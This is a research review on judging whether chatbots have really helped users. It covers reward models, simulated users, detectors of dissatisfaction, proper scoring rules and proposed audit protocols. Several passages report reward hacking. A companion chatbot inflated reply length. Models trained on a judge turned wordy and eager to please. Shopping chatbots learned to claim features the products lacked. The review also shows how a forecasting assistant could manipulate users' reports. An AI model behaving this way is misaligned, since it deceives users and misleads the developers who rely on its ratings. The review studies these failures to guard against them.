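Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a case early in the training of a companion chatbot at the company NatureSelect. One reward model scored each reply's empathy as a single number. It had chosen the better of two replies in 98% of test cases, but it had also learned to prefer longer replies, because the better replies in its training data were usually longer. During training, the chatbot learned that length raised its score, and it soon wrote as much as the system allowed.

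Scoring each reply against a fixed reference reply, instead of on its own, delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Giving a yes-or-no reward for beating the reference, instead of a probability, also helped. The most effective change was using a different judge, which first reasoned in words about what the user needed and then compared the two replies. With this judge, the chatbot's reward rose steadily and its replies did not grow out of control.

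The second judge was right in 93% of test cases, fewer than the first, but its test was stricter because it had to choose correctly whichever order the replies came in. A reward model's accuracy on existing replies is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training, when a chatbot produces new replies to raise the score. Yudkowsky raised the same problem when he objected to rewarding smiles.

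The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the model it was trained from succeeded in none. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judged those conversations and had also written the reference replies used in training, so the test was not fully independent.

*Echo-N1* criticises SAGE for using one model both to play the user and to score the conversation. In *EMPA*, from the same company, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give these jobs to separate models. One plays the user, and another looks for evidence that each exchange helped or harmed the user. A fixed rule then turns that evidence into numbers. They warn that a single score for empathy encourages exaggerated sympathy that may not meet the user's needs. Separating the jobs makes it harder for a model to confirm its own judgement, but the evidence still comes from a simulated person.

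In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) could check a judge's scores against what people had written. They trained a small model to predict the next line in everyday conversations. In one approach, the judge, a language model, compared each prediction with the real line and rewarded similar meaning and complete information. In the other, the reward depended on the probability the model assigned to the real line. The first number in the table measures that probability on a scale where values closer to zero are better. The second shows how often people preferred the model's line to the real one in a blind test.

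| Trained on | Log-probability of the real line | Preferred to the real line |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's scores, with written reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real lines, with written reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model's lines became wordy and too eager to please. Reasoning before each line made this worse, though it helped the model trained on real lines. (In *Echo-N1*, it was the judge's reasoning that helped.) The conversations were not about distress, and the blind test used only 100 examples and two annotators. Still, the judge was easy to exploit even though it was given the real line. A simulator that scores feelings has no real answer to compare with, so it may be at least as easy to exploit.

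Training on lines from real conversations teaches a model what people say next, but to teach it what comforts them, developers need ratings from people who have had the conversations. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) describes a reward model trained partly on scores that participants gave to real conversations. The model is also trained to rate artificial versions of those conversations above the originals when they fit the researchers' definition of empathy. If a participant was happy with a brisk answer, that part of the training conflicts with the participant's rating. Using only the participants' scores would avoid this conflict, but those scores, like a thumbs-up, could still reward a chatbot for taking the user's side.

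## Whether language models can tell that a person is satisfied

If a chatbot could infer satisfaction from what people type, it could estimate satisfaction for every conversation, not just the few that people rate. A fair test compares the model's estimates with the users' own judgments. Many researchers instead use the judgments of outside readers, who can misjudge users' satisfaction as doctors and nurses misjudge patients' pain, or of a second language model, which may make the same mistakes as the first. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) looked at 31 papers on personalised language systems from one 2025 conference and found that only two included studies with real users.

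### Silence, thanks and a change of subject

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns. A language model detected emotion in about 8% of their messages, nearly all of it negative. Developers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to use the tool over the following four weeks (a correlation of 0.15).

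Only 32 turns had both a click and an emotional message, so the main accuracy check used labels from two of the researchers. The model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time, which shows that it labels messages much as another observer would.

A message may reveal little about whether the developer is satisfied. The labelling instructions allow the answer "cannot judge" when a developer states a new task, pastes a new error message without comment, or asks about something unrelated. A new task could mean that the last answer worked, or that the developer has given up on the previous task.

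Thanks count as satisfaction under these instructions. That is usually reasonable, but people also say thank you to end a conversation. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) includes a conversation in which an assistant names the wrong television episode, apologises twice and keeps the user waiting. The user complains about the delay, changes the subject, and finally says, "Nope, I got to go. Thanks for talking to me."

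Satisfaction is even harder to judge when the person says nothing more. Nam and colleagues judge each reply by the message that follows it, so they can't score the last reply in a conversation. This excludes about 6,300 replies, roughly one in six, including every one after which a developer decided to stop. Those replies matter most for judging completion, because the developer may have left with a solution or in disgust.

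### Finding the disappointed user

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The detector's task was to identify which messages came right after one of those replies. Of 824 messages in 107 English conversations, 17.8% did.

The study scores detectors by average precision. The detector ranks all the messages from most to least likely to have followed a dissatisfying reply. For each message that really did follow one, one calculates the share of real cases among the messages ranked up to and including it, and then averages those shares. If two of ten messages are real cases and the detector ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so its average precision is 75%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about 17.8% on this data.

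The best detector scored 33.2%, about 15 points above chance. In use, roughly two out of three of its flags would be false alarms. GPT-5.1, which is no longer a leading model, scored between 19% and 26% when the researchers gave it only instructions.

The users' messages added little. One small trained model scored 33.1% when it read only the user's message and 32.0% when it read only the assistant's reply. Giving GPT-5.1 both texts lowered its score from about 26% to 20%, apparently because it misclassified ordinary changes of subject as dissatisfaction. Some dissatisfied users sent only a word or two, such as "SHORTER" or, after asking for "10 more" ideas, "5 more". Other users sent very similar messages without being dissatisfied.

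A detector like this would also miss everyone who leaves without a word. Saito and colleagues started with 157 English conversations but dropped 50, nearly a third, because the user had left straight after the bad reply and so showed no reaction. Dissatisfying replies may also be rarer in everyday use than in a collection built around them. If so, a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false, as happened with the pain threshold at the Maastricht cancer clinic.

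The signs of dissatisfaction may also differ between languages. A comparison with the user's previous message helped some detectors in English but not in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though the samples of 6 to 26 conversations are too small to settle this. Even a perfect detector of dissatisfaction could not confirm that someone was satisfied, because users may leave a reply unmarked when they merely put up with it.

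### Whether it helps to know the person

People judge the same reply differently, so a model might predict satisfaction better if it had information about the person giving the rating. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) tested this using ratings from 115 native Chinese speakers, many of them students. The participants planned recipes, presents, trips and ways to learn a skill with an AI assistant, following their own needs and tastes. After each conversation, they rated every reply from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied) and chose a reason for any rating of 3 or below. About 84% of the 8,060 ratings were 4 or 5. Because participants rated the replies afterwards, the way a conversation ended may have affected their ratings of earlier replies.

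The researchers had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, write notes on each person based on their ratings in other kinds of tasks. The notes described how generously the person rates and what raises a reply from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5. The model then used the notes to score new replies, and a final step adjusted the scores to match the distribution of that person's earlier ratings.

With the notes and the final step, the model's scores correlated at 0.36 with the person's own ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best judge without personal information. In a smaller test with 20 people, GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 using the same method, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in ratings unexplained.

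Much of the benefit may come from knowing how generously someone rates. A far simpler method, which copied the person's rating of the most similar earlier reply, reached 0.33. The notes helped more with finding replies rated 3 or below. The measure for this, F1, is high only if a judge catches most of the poor replies and most of its flags are right. It was 0.37 with notes and 0.24 with copied ratings. Flagging every reply would score about 0.27, and only one of the five judges without personal information did better than that.

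Wang and colleagues then used their evaluator, a small model, to predict how well different chatbots would satisfy these users. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked highest, but no user rated the chatbots' replies. The researchers recommend this method only for screening systems before a study with people.

Balepur and colleagues had less success. They built a research assistant that profiles a scientist from papers they pick, suggests ways to tailor a report, and writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists made 1,044 judgements of its profiles, suggestions and reports, and 73% were favourable. The team then gave four language models the same material, a definition of each common fault and six worked examples, and asked them whether the user would be satisfied.

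For each item that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always answering "satisfied" would be right about two thirds of the time. None of the four models did significantly better. The test was hard because the researchers chose one of the two liked items to closely resemble the disliked one in style. But some of the users' reasons weren't in the text, such as doubting that the tool could carry out a suggestion, or finding a statement about themselves accurate but unimportant. Balepur and colleagues accept that a better prompt, or training on more verdicts of this kind, might improve the result.

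These judges could read the papers a scientist had chosen, while the evaluator in the Chinese study knew how each person had rated dozens of earlier replies. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but past ratings seem more useful than chosen papers.

### The course of the conversation

The strongest results come from Gooding and Grefenstette, who analyzed about 2,100 conversations with an assistant, each rated by its user on a five-point scale. They converted every message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that a program could measure how far apart two messages are. The program uses only these distances and the timing of the turns, not the words themselves, to determine whether the assistant is repeating itself, how far the conversation has strayed from the user's stated goal, and whether the replies are becoming less relevant.

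The researchers gave each method pairs of conversations with different ratings and measured how well it picked the higher-rated one. They tested each method only on users whose conversations were not in its training data.

| What the method used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| The course of the conversation | 68.2% |
| A language model reading the transcript | 70.0% |
| Both | 80.2% |

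The two sources probably complement each other because they fail in different settings. The course of the conversation was the better guide in brainstorming, and the transcript was better in accessibility support, where users tend to say more openly whether they are satisfied.

Users gave lower ratings to long conversations and to those in which the assistant repeated itself. Ratings fell most when a user patiently stuck to the same request while the replies drifted away from it. Users gave higher ratings to conversations that started badly and improved than to ones that started well and got worse. Straying from the goal lowered ratings in troubleshooting but had no clear effect in brainstorming.

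This is good evidence that users' verdicts leave traces that a reader of the text can miss. But choosing the better of two conversations is easier than deciding whether one person is satisfied, which an assistant must do before it can stop. Some of the measures also depend on how the conversation ended, so the 80% may not hold halfway through, when the assistant still has to decide whether to continue.

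### Simulated users compared with people

Developers who lack verdicts from real users often rely on simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on a customer service test. The test has 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and three people attempted each one with the same AI agent. The table uses GPT-4o as the example of a simulated user, except in the last row.

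| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Short messages | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Messages switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| Tasks the agent completed | Up to 77.8% | 63.6% |

Simulated users tended to supply all the details at once and to try something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to tell the agent it was being ridiculous. On an index of how closely simulators resemble people in behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and a prompt based on these findings lowered one model's score from 70.9 to 64.6.

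People also answered questions about how each conversation had gone, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. On scales of three to five points, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did and overestimated their willingness to use it again by 0.83 points. It rated task success slightly too low. A company that relied on these ratings would think its customers were happier with the experience than they were.

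An automatic check of the final database did not match people's verdicts either. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can't see the database, so some were probably wrong about the outcome, but they would still be the ones deciding whether to come back.

#### Which people the simulator resembles

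In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's success rate with simulated users predicts its success rate with people. They chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. Participants in four countries then attempted the same tasks with the agent. The calibration error is the gap between the two success rates, averaged across the levels and weighted by the number of human attempts at each.

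For Americans the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with only 39.0% of people on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation. Some of that second gap is probably chance, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of failing five times in a row.

The differences between groups are unlikely to be due to chance, since everyone drew on the same tasks. The error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 15.6 points in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. A developer who tested only on simulated users would overlook the people the agent served worst.

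Participants in both studies played customers with assigned goals. A real customer who has lost a refund might be even less like the polite simulator.

#### Disagreement in the wrong places

Simulated users can push back more often than real ones. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had models write the user's next message in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

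The simulator's reactions depended more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken belief, the simulator objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In objecting, it was often arguing against the person it was supposed to be playing. Two Claude models reacted to a challenge more like people did, but they pushed back far too often overall. Language models labelled all these reactions and judged who was right, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison with users' own verdicts.

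A simulator that corrects the assistant's facts could still be useful for testing accuracy, but it is a poor stand-in for the man at midnight, who may accept a comforting falsehood about his fiancée because he wants to believe it. Huang also found that simulated users rarely left without replying and never changed the subject, though the instructions probably discouraged changing the subject. An assistant tested only on simulated users would rarely have to interpret silence, as it must with real people.

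## Training and auditing the judgement that a person has been helped

An assistant can't observe whether a silent user is satisfied, but it could learn how often its guesses are right. For each conversation, a developer would need the probability the assistant gave that the person would later report relief, and what the person later said. Researchers have tested parts of this approach on factual questions and shopping advice, but its use for comfort or pain relief is still a proposal.

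### Rewarding an accurate forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where relief counts as 1 and no relief as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose an assistant gives a 90% chance that a woman will say tomorrow that their conversation helped. If she says yes, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and if she says no, it is 0.9² = 0.81.

If her true chance of saying yes is p and the assistant forecasts q, its average score is

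(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

For a given p, the assistant does best by forecasting p. If p is 0.6, an honest forecast scores 0.24 on average and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.33, where lower is better. Statisticians call a score that rewards honesty like this a proper scoring rule.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this kind of training on questions with known answers. Ordinary training gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knew. They had a small open model state its confidence with each answer, and subtracted from its reward the squared difference between that confidence and the 1 or 0 (the Brier score). On factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On kinds of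 question the model had not trained on, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training.

The model was still only fairly good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one of each, it was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time. Similarly, an assistant that estimated a 75% chance of relief for every user could be right on average but unable to tell which users still needed help.

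The choice of scoring rule also matters. With the Brier score, a model that honestly reports a confidence of p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so answers that are more likely to be right always earn more. With the logarithmic score, another proper rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average if the model reports its confidence honestly. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, so the model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends this work to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer varies with the stated confidence, and reports that reward hacking of confidence scores occurs on practical datasets.

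### Keeping the assistant away from the later report

A model's stated confidence doesn't change the answer to a factual question, but an assistant can influence what a person later reports. The expected squared error of a forecast is at least p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. This minimum is largest at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain, so an assistant rewarded only for accurate forecasts gains by making people predictable. If it leaves a man with a 60% chance of relief, its average error can't be lower than 0.24, but it can reduce that to about 0.02 by being so rude that his chance falls to 2%.

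Adding a reward for relief removes the incentive to be rude, but it gives the assistant a reason to get a "yes" by any means, such as telling the man how much his approval matters to it. The assistant should be able to change how he feels, but not to put pressure on his answer (the b in the earlier formula for a reported score).

One proposal is to use two models. The first helps the user. The second reads the finished conversation and forecasts what the user will say when someone else questions them the next day, in wording that neither model can change. Only the second model is trained on the Brier score. This protects the forecaster's training better than the helper's, because the helper would still need its own reward, and if that reward depends on the same answers, the helper could learn to influence them during the conversation.

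The user should not see the forecast either, because seeing it could change the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers then use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In this example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once published.

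*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a formula that shows how this can reward a dishonest forecast. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of relief, and hearing a forecast moves that chance 40% of the way towards the forecast. The forecast with the best average Brier score is then 80%, although hearing it raises the chance to only 68%. If the chance starts at 30%, the best-scoring forecast is zero, and hearing it lowers the chance to 18%.

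Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases where the forecaster can influence the outcome. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. If the forecaster's influence is limited, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small for a yes-or-no outcome, but not for three or more outcomes. Asking whether someone was relieved is therefore safer in this respect than asking whether they felt better, worse or the same. Chan proposes a fixed payment with a penalty for forecasts that fail an audit, but doesn't know how to impose that penalty on software.

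A forecast hidden from the user can still affect them if the assistant uses it to decide when to stop. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, analyse forecasts that are conditional on what happens next. An assistant would estimate the probability of relief both if it stops now and if it continues. As long as the forecasts affect the person only through that choice, each has a correct value. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still reward false forecasts. For example, the assistant could forecast that continuing has no chance of bringing relief and then stop, so nobody would find out whether the forecast was true.

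### Feedback after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a different remedy, delaying the rating until the consequences are known. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' details. A language model played the shopper, chose a product and rated the advice. It gave the rating immediately in one version, and in the other only after learning the simulated result of the purchase, such as whether the television had the 8K screen the shopper needed.

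Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products lacked. As training went on, shoppers' satisfaction rose while the value of their choices fell. Two hundred people then used chatbots trained in the two ways. They chose a product and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
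|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. The training also seems to have made the second chatbot more honest about other subjects, since it did better on standard tests of truthfulness.

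The method works because the simulated result depends on the product, not on what the chatbot said about it. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can help, provided the chatbot's words don't influence the simulator's errors. This condition is harder to meet when the chatbot's goal is to comfort someone. A simulator can check whether a television has an 8K screen from a list of its features. To predict whether the man at midnight will sleep, it would have to read the conversation, so the chatbot could mislead it the same way it misleads the man. Simulated users are also more polite and compliant than real ones.

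Training on people's real reports from the next day would remove the need for the simulator. But these reports arrive slowly, and most people would not answer, as companies that train feeds on surveys have found. So although training on delayed ratings has worked for shopping advice, it is still only a proposal for comforting people.

### When to ask, stop or hand over

An assistant with reliable forecasts could compare its options. Suppose it estimates the chance that the man at midnight will say tomorrow evening that he coped. If the chance is 55% if it stops now and 57% if it continues for another half-hour, continuing isn't worth his lost sleep. If it predicts that ringing his brother would raise the chance to 75%, it should suggest that and help him do it.

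As in the dosing example, asking is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the system does. "Would you like to keep talking or try to sleep?" may be more useful than asking how he feels for the third time. The system should stop when he wants to stop, or when more help is likely to burden him more than it benefits him. In both cases he may not feel relieved yet, so the system should record why it stopped and not count every ending as a success.

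Some situations call for a person regardless of the forecasts. A patient whose breathing slows needs a nurse or doctor at once, and someone who is thinking about suicide or is too confused to answer reliably needs human support. Repeated conversations about the same problem without progress are a less urgent reason to involve somebody else.

These rules for stopping and handing over are proposals, but companies already use simple forms of handover. Anthropic runs a small model that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in conversations with its assistant, Claude, on Claude.ai. When the model finds them, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. The banner is triggered by signs of danger, not by a lack of progress. It also can't ensure that the user reaches anyone, so a company would have to follow up to learn whether the handover worked.

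### A protocol for auditing completion judgements

Trial designers and survey researchers already use most parts of the following protocol, but combining them to audit an assistant's completion judgements is a proposal.

1. The company and an independent auditor agree on the target before they collect any data. For a midnight conversation, it could be whether the user says the next evening that he was calm enough to sleep. If they chose the target afterwards, the company could pick whichever result looked best.
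2. Whenever the assistant stops, continues or hands over, it logs the decision and the probability that the person has reached the target or will do so.
3. The auditor draws a random sample of finished cases and contacts those people after a fixed delay. The assistant doesn't know whom the auditor will choose.
4. The auditor counts undertreatment and overtreatment separately.
5. In some borderline cases, where either choice is safe, chance decides whether the help stops or continues.

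People should agree to the audit in advance, so the results apply only to the kinds of people who agree. The auditor should also sample extra cases from groups that are small or at higher risk. If a chatbot manipulated only 2% of its users, as one did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a simple random sample of 200 users would include about four who were manipulated.

#### People who don't answer

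Suppose an assistant records in its log that 90% of users were relieved. The auditor samples 200 of them, and 120 answer. Of those who answer, 90 (75%) say they were relieved.

If none of the other 80 was relieved, the share in the sample is 90/200, or 45%. If all of them were, it is 170/200, or 85%, which is still below the claimed 90%. The auditor can't tell where in this range the true share lies without making assumptions about the people who did not answer.

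Sampling error makes little difference to that conclusion. Even if everyone who did not answer had been relieved, the sample of 200 would contain only 170 relieved people. If 90% of all users had been relieved, a random sample of that size would contain 170 or fewer relieved people only about 2% of the time.

The width of the range equals the share who did not answer, here 40 percentage points, so a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow it. Following up with some of the missing people would help more. If the auditor picks 20 of the 80 people who did not answer at random, reaches all of them by telephone, and finds that 10 were relieved, the best estimate is that 40 of the 80 were relieved. That brings the total to 130 of 200, or 65%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 calls, but it uses evidence about the people who had not answered.

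#### Two kinds of error

A single error rate doesn't show whether an assistant tends to stop too early or go on too long. Suppose two assistants each misjudge 20 of 100 cases. One stops too early 18 times and goes on too long twice, and the other does the reverse. Both are 80% accurate, but the first needs to be slower to stop and the second quicker.

The auditor can look for undertreatment by asking people whether they still needed help when it ended, and what happened next. Asking whether the help went on longer than they wanted lets the auditor count unwanted overtreatment. Harmful overtreatment is harder to detect, because a man who enjoyed talking until three in the morning may not connect the late night with a bad day at work afterwards.

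#### Letting chance decide some cases

Follow-up alone can't show that extra help was needless. If a woman talks to the assistant for another half-hour and feels fine the next day, the auditor doesn't know how she would have felt without it. Distress often eases without further help, so a night's sleep may have been enough.

The auditor could learn more by randomly stopping or continuing help in some borderline cases, then comparing the two groups the next day. If 70% of those whose help stopped and 80% of those whose help continued say they coped, the extra help was probably worthwhile for some of them. If the figures are nearly equal in a large enough trial, most of the extra help was needless. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 290 people in each group, as in the pain trial sketched earlier, but detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 in each.

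Randomly assigning people to one of two options is acceptable only if a careful helper could reasonably choose either. Anyone in danger should be left out, and people in both groups must be free to leave or ask for more help. The auditor should compare everyone by their originally assigned group, because people who come back for more help are probably those doing worst.

Random choice also addresses the problem that Boeken and colleagues identified. When the assistant says that continuing is hopeless, the random choice will sometimes be to continue anyway, so the auditor can check the forecast. Someone other than the assistant has to decide which cases are borderline, because the assistant could otherwise keep awkward cases out of the random choice by claiming to be certain.

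### Outcome monitoring in psychotherapy

Psychotherapists have an established practice, called routine outcome monitoring, that covers part of this. The questionnaire alerts that Lambert's group tested are one form of it, and researchers have run many other trials.

The results are positive but uneven. *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation* cites pooled analyses in which feedback improved outcomes by 0.22 to 0.53 SD for clients who had gone off track, and by 0.70 SD when therapists also received tools for finding the problem. It also cites a Cochrane review that rated the evidence low in quality. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* cites an analysis of 12 studies in which the average effect was only 0.10 SD and was not found at later follow-up. According to *Implementation of a routine outcome monitoring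 and feedback system for psychotherapy*, the most comprehensive analysis found that feedback reduced dropout by 20%.

*Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* points out that some trials' measures of success were not independent of the questionnaires used for feedback. This can make feedback look more effective than it is, because therapists who see the scores may focus on whatever the questionnaire covers. An outside auditor using a different measure would avoid this problem.

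The most relevant evidence on when to stop treatment concerns its efficiency. *Feedback from Outcome Measures and Treatment Effectiveness, Treatment Efficiency, and Collaborative Practice* found that feedback made treatment less efficient for off-track clients in four of six studies, and more efficient for on-track clients in two of four. Therapists may have treated clients who were doing badly for longer and finished sooner with those who were doing well, as a good stopping rule should have them do. But these studies did not ask therapists how likely it was that a client had finished and compare their answers with how the client fared. Hannan and colleagues did collect therapists' forecasts, but these were about whether clients would end therapy worse off.

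### Companies' own wellbeing tests

AI companies mostly test whether a chatbot's replies are appropriate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on conversations about severe mental illness, suicide and emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, automated graders found that 97% of an updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standards, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated replies on these subjects agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score near 100% partly reflects which standard the company chose.

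OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard pre-release tests. According to OpenAI, the automated test checks whether a reply contains anything the company's policy forbids. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor in tests for users under 18, including tests of emotional reliance. A reply can pass all of these tests and still leave the user as distressed as before.

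Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results from whole conversations about suicide and self-harm in which another Claude model plays the user. The model behaved appropriately throughout 60% of these conversations (±14 percentage points) without the standing instructions that Claude.ai adds, and throughout 94% with them. Reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, so Anthropic changed the instructions.

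Anthropic's tests come closer than most to measuring whether a model stops helping at the right point, because they check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, which is a form of overtreatment. But the graders judge Claude's behaviour, and the user is simulated, so nobody can report the next day whether the reply helped. None of these published tests compares a person's later report with the model's own judgement that the person had been helped.

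### Audits and reports required by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess serious risks from their services, including harm to people's mental wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met their legal duties. The audit could include examining how a company assessed the risks of its feed. The Act does not require the auditor to follow up with users to ask whether a feed or a chatbot helped them.

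California's *SB 243*, which the governor approved in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a public procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and for directing users to crisis helplines. The law firm Epstein Becker Green adds that users whom the company knows to be minors must get a reminder every three hours to take a break. This reminder is based on time and takes no account of whether the user has had enough help.

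From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean that more users were in danger or that the software had become better at detecting them, and it doesn't show whether anyone got help. An earlier version of the bill, as summarised for the California Legislature, included regular audits by an independent third party. These would have checked compliance with the bill, so a company could have passed without any user being asked whether they had been helped.
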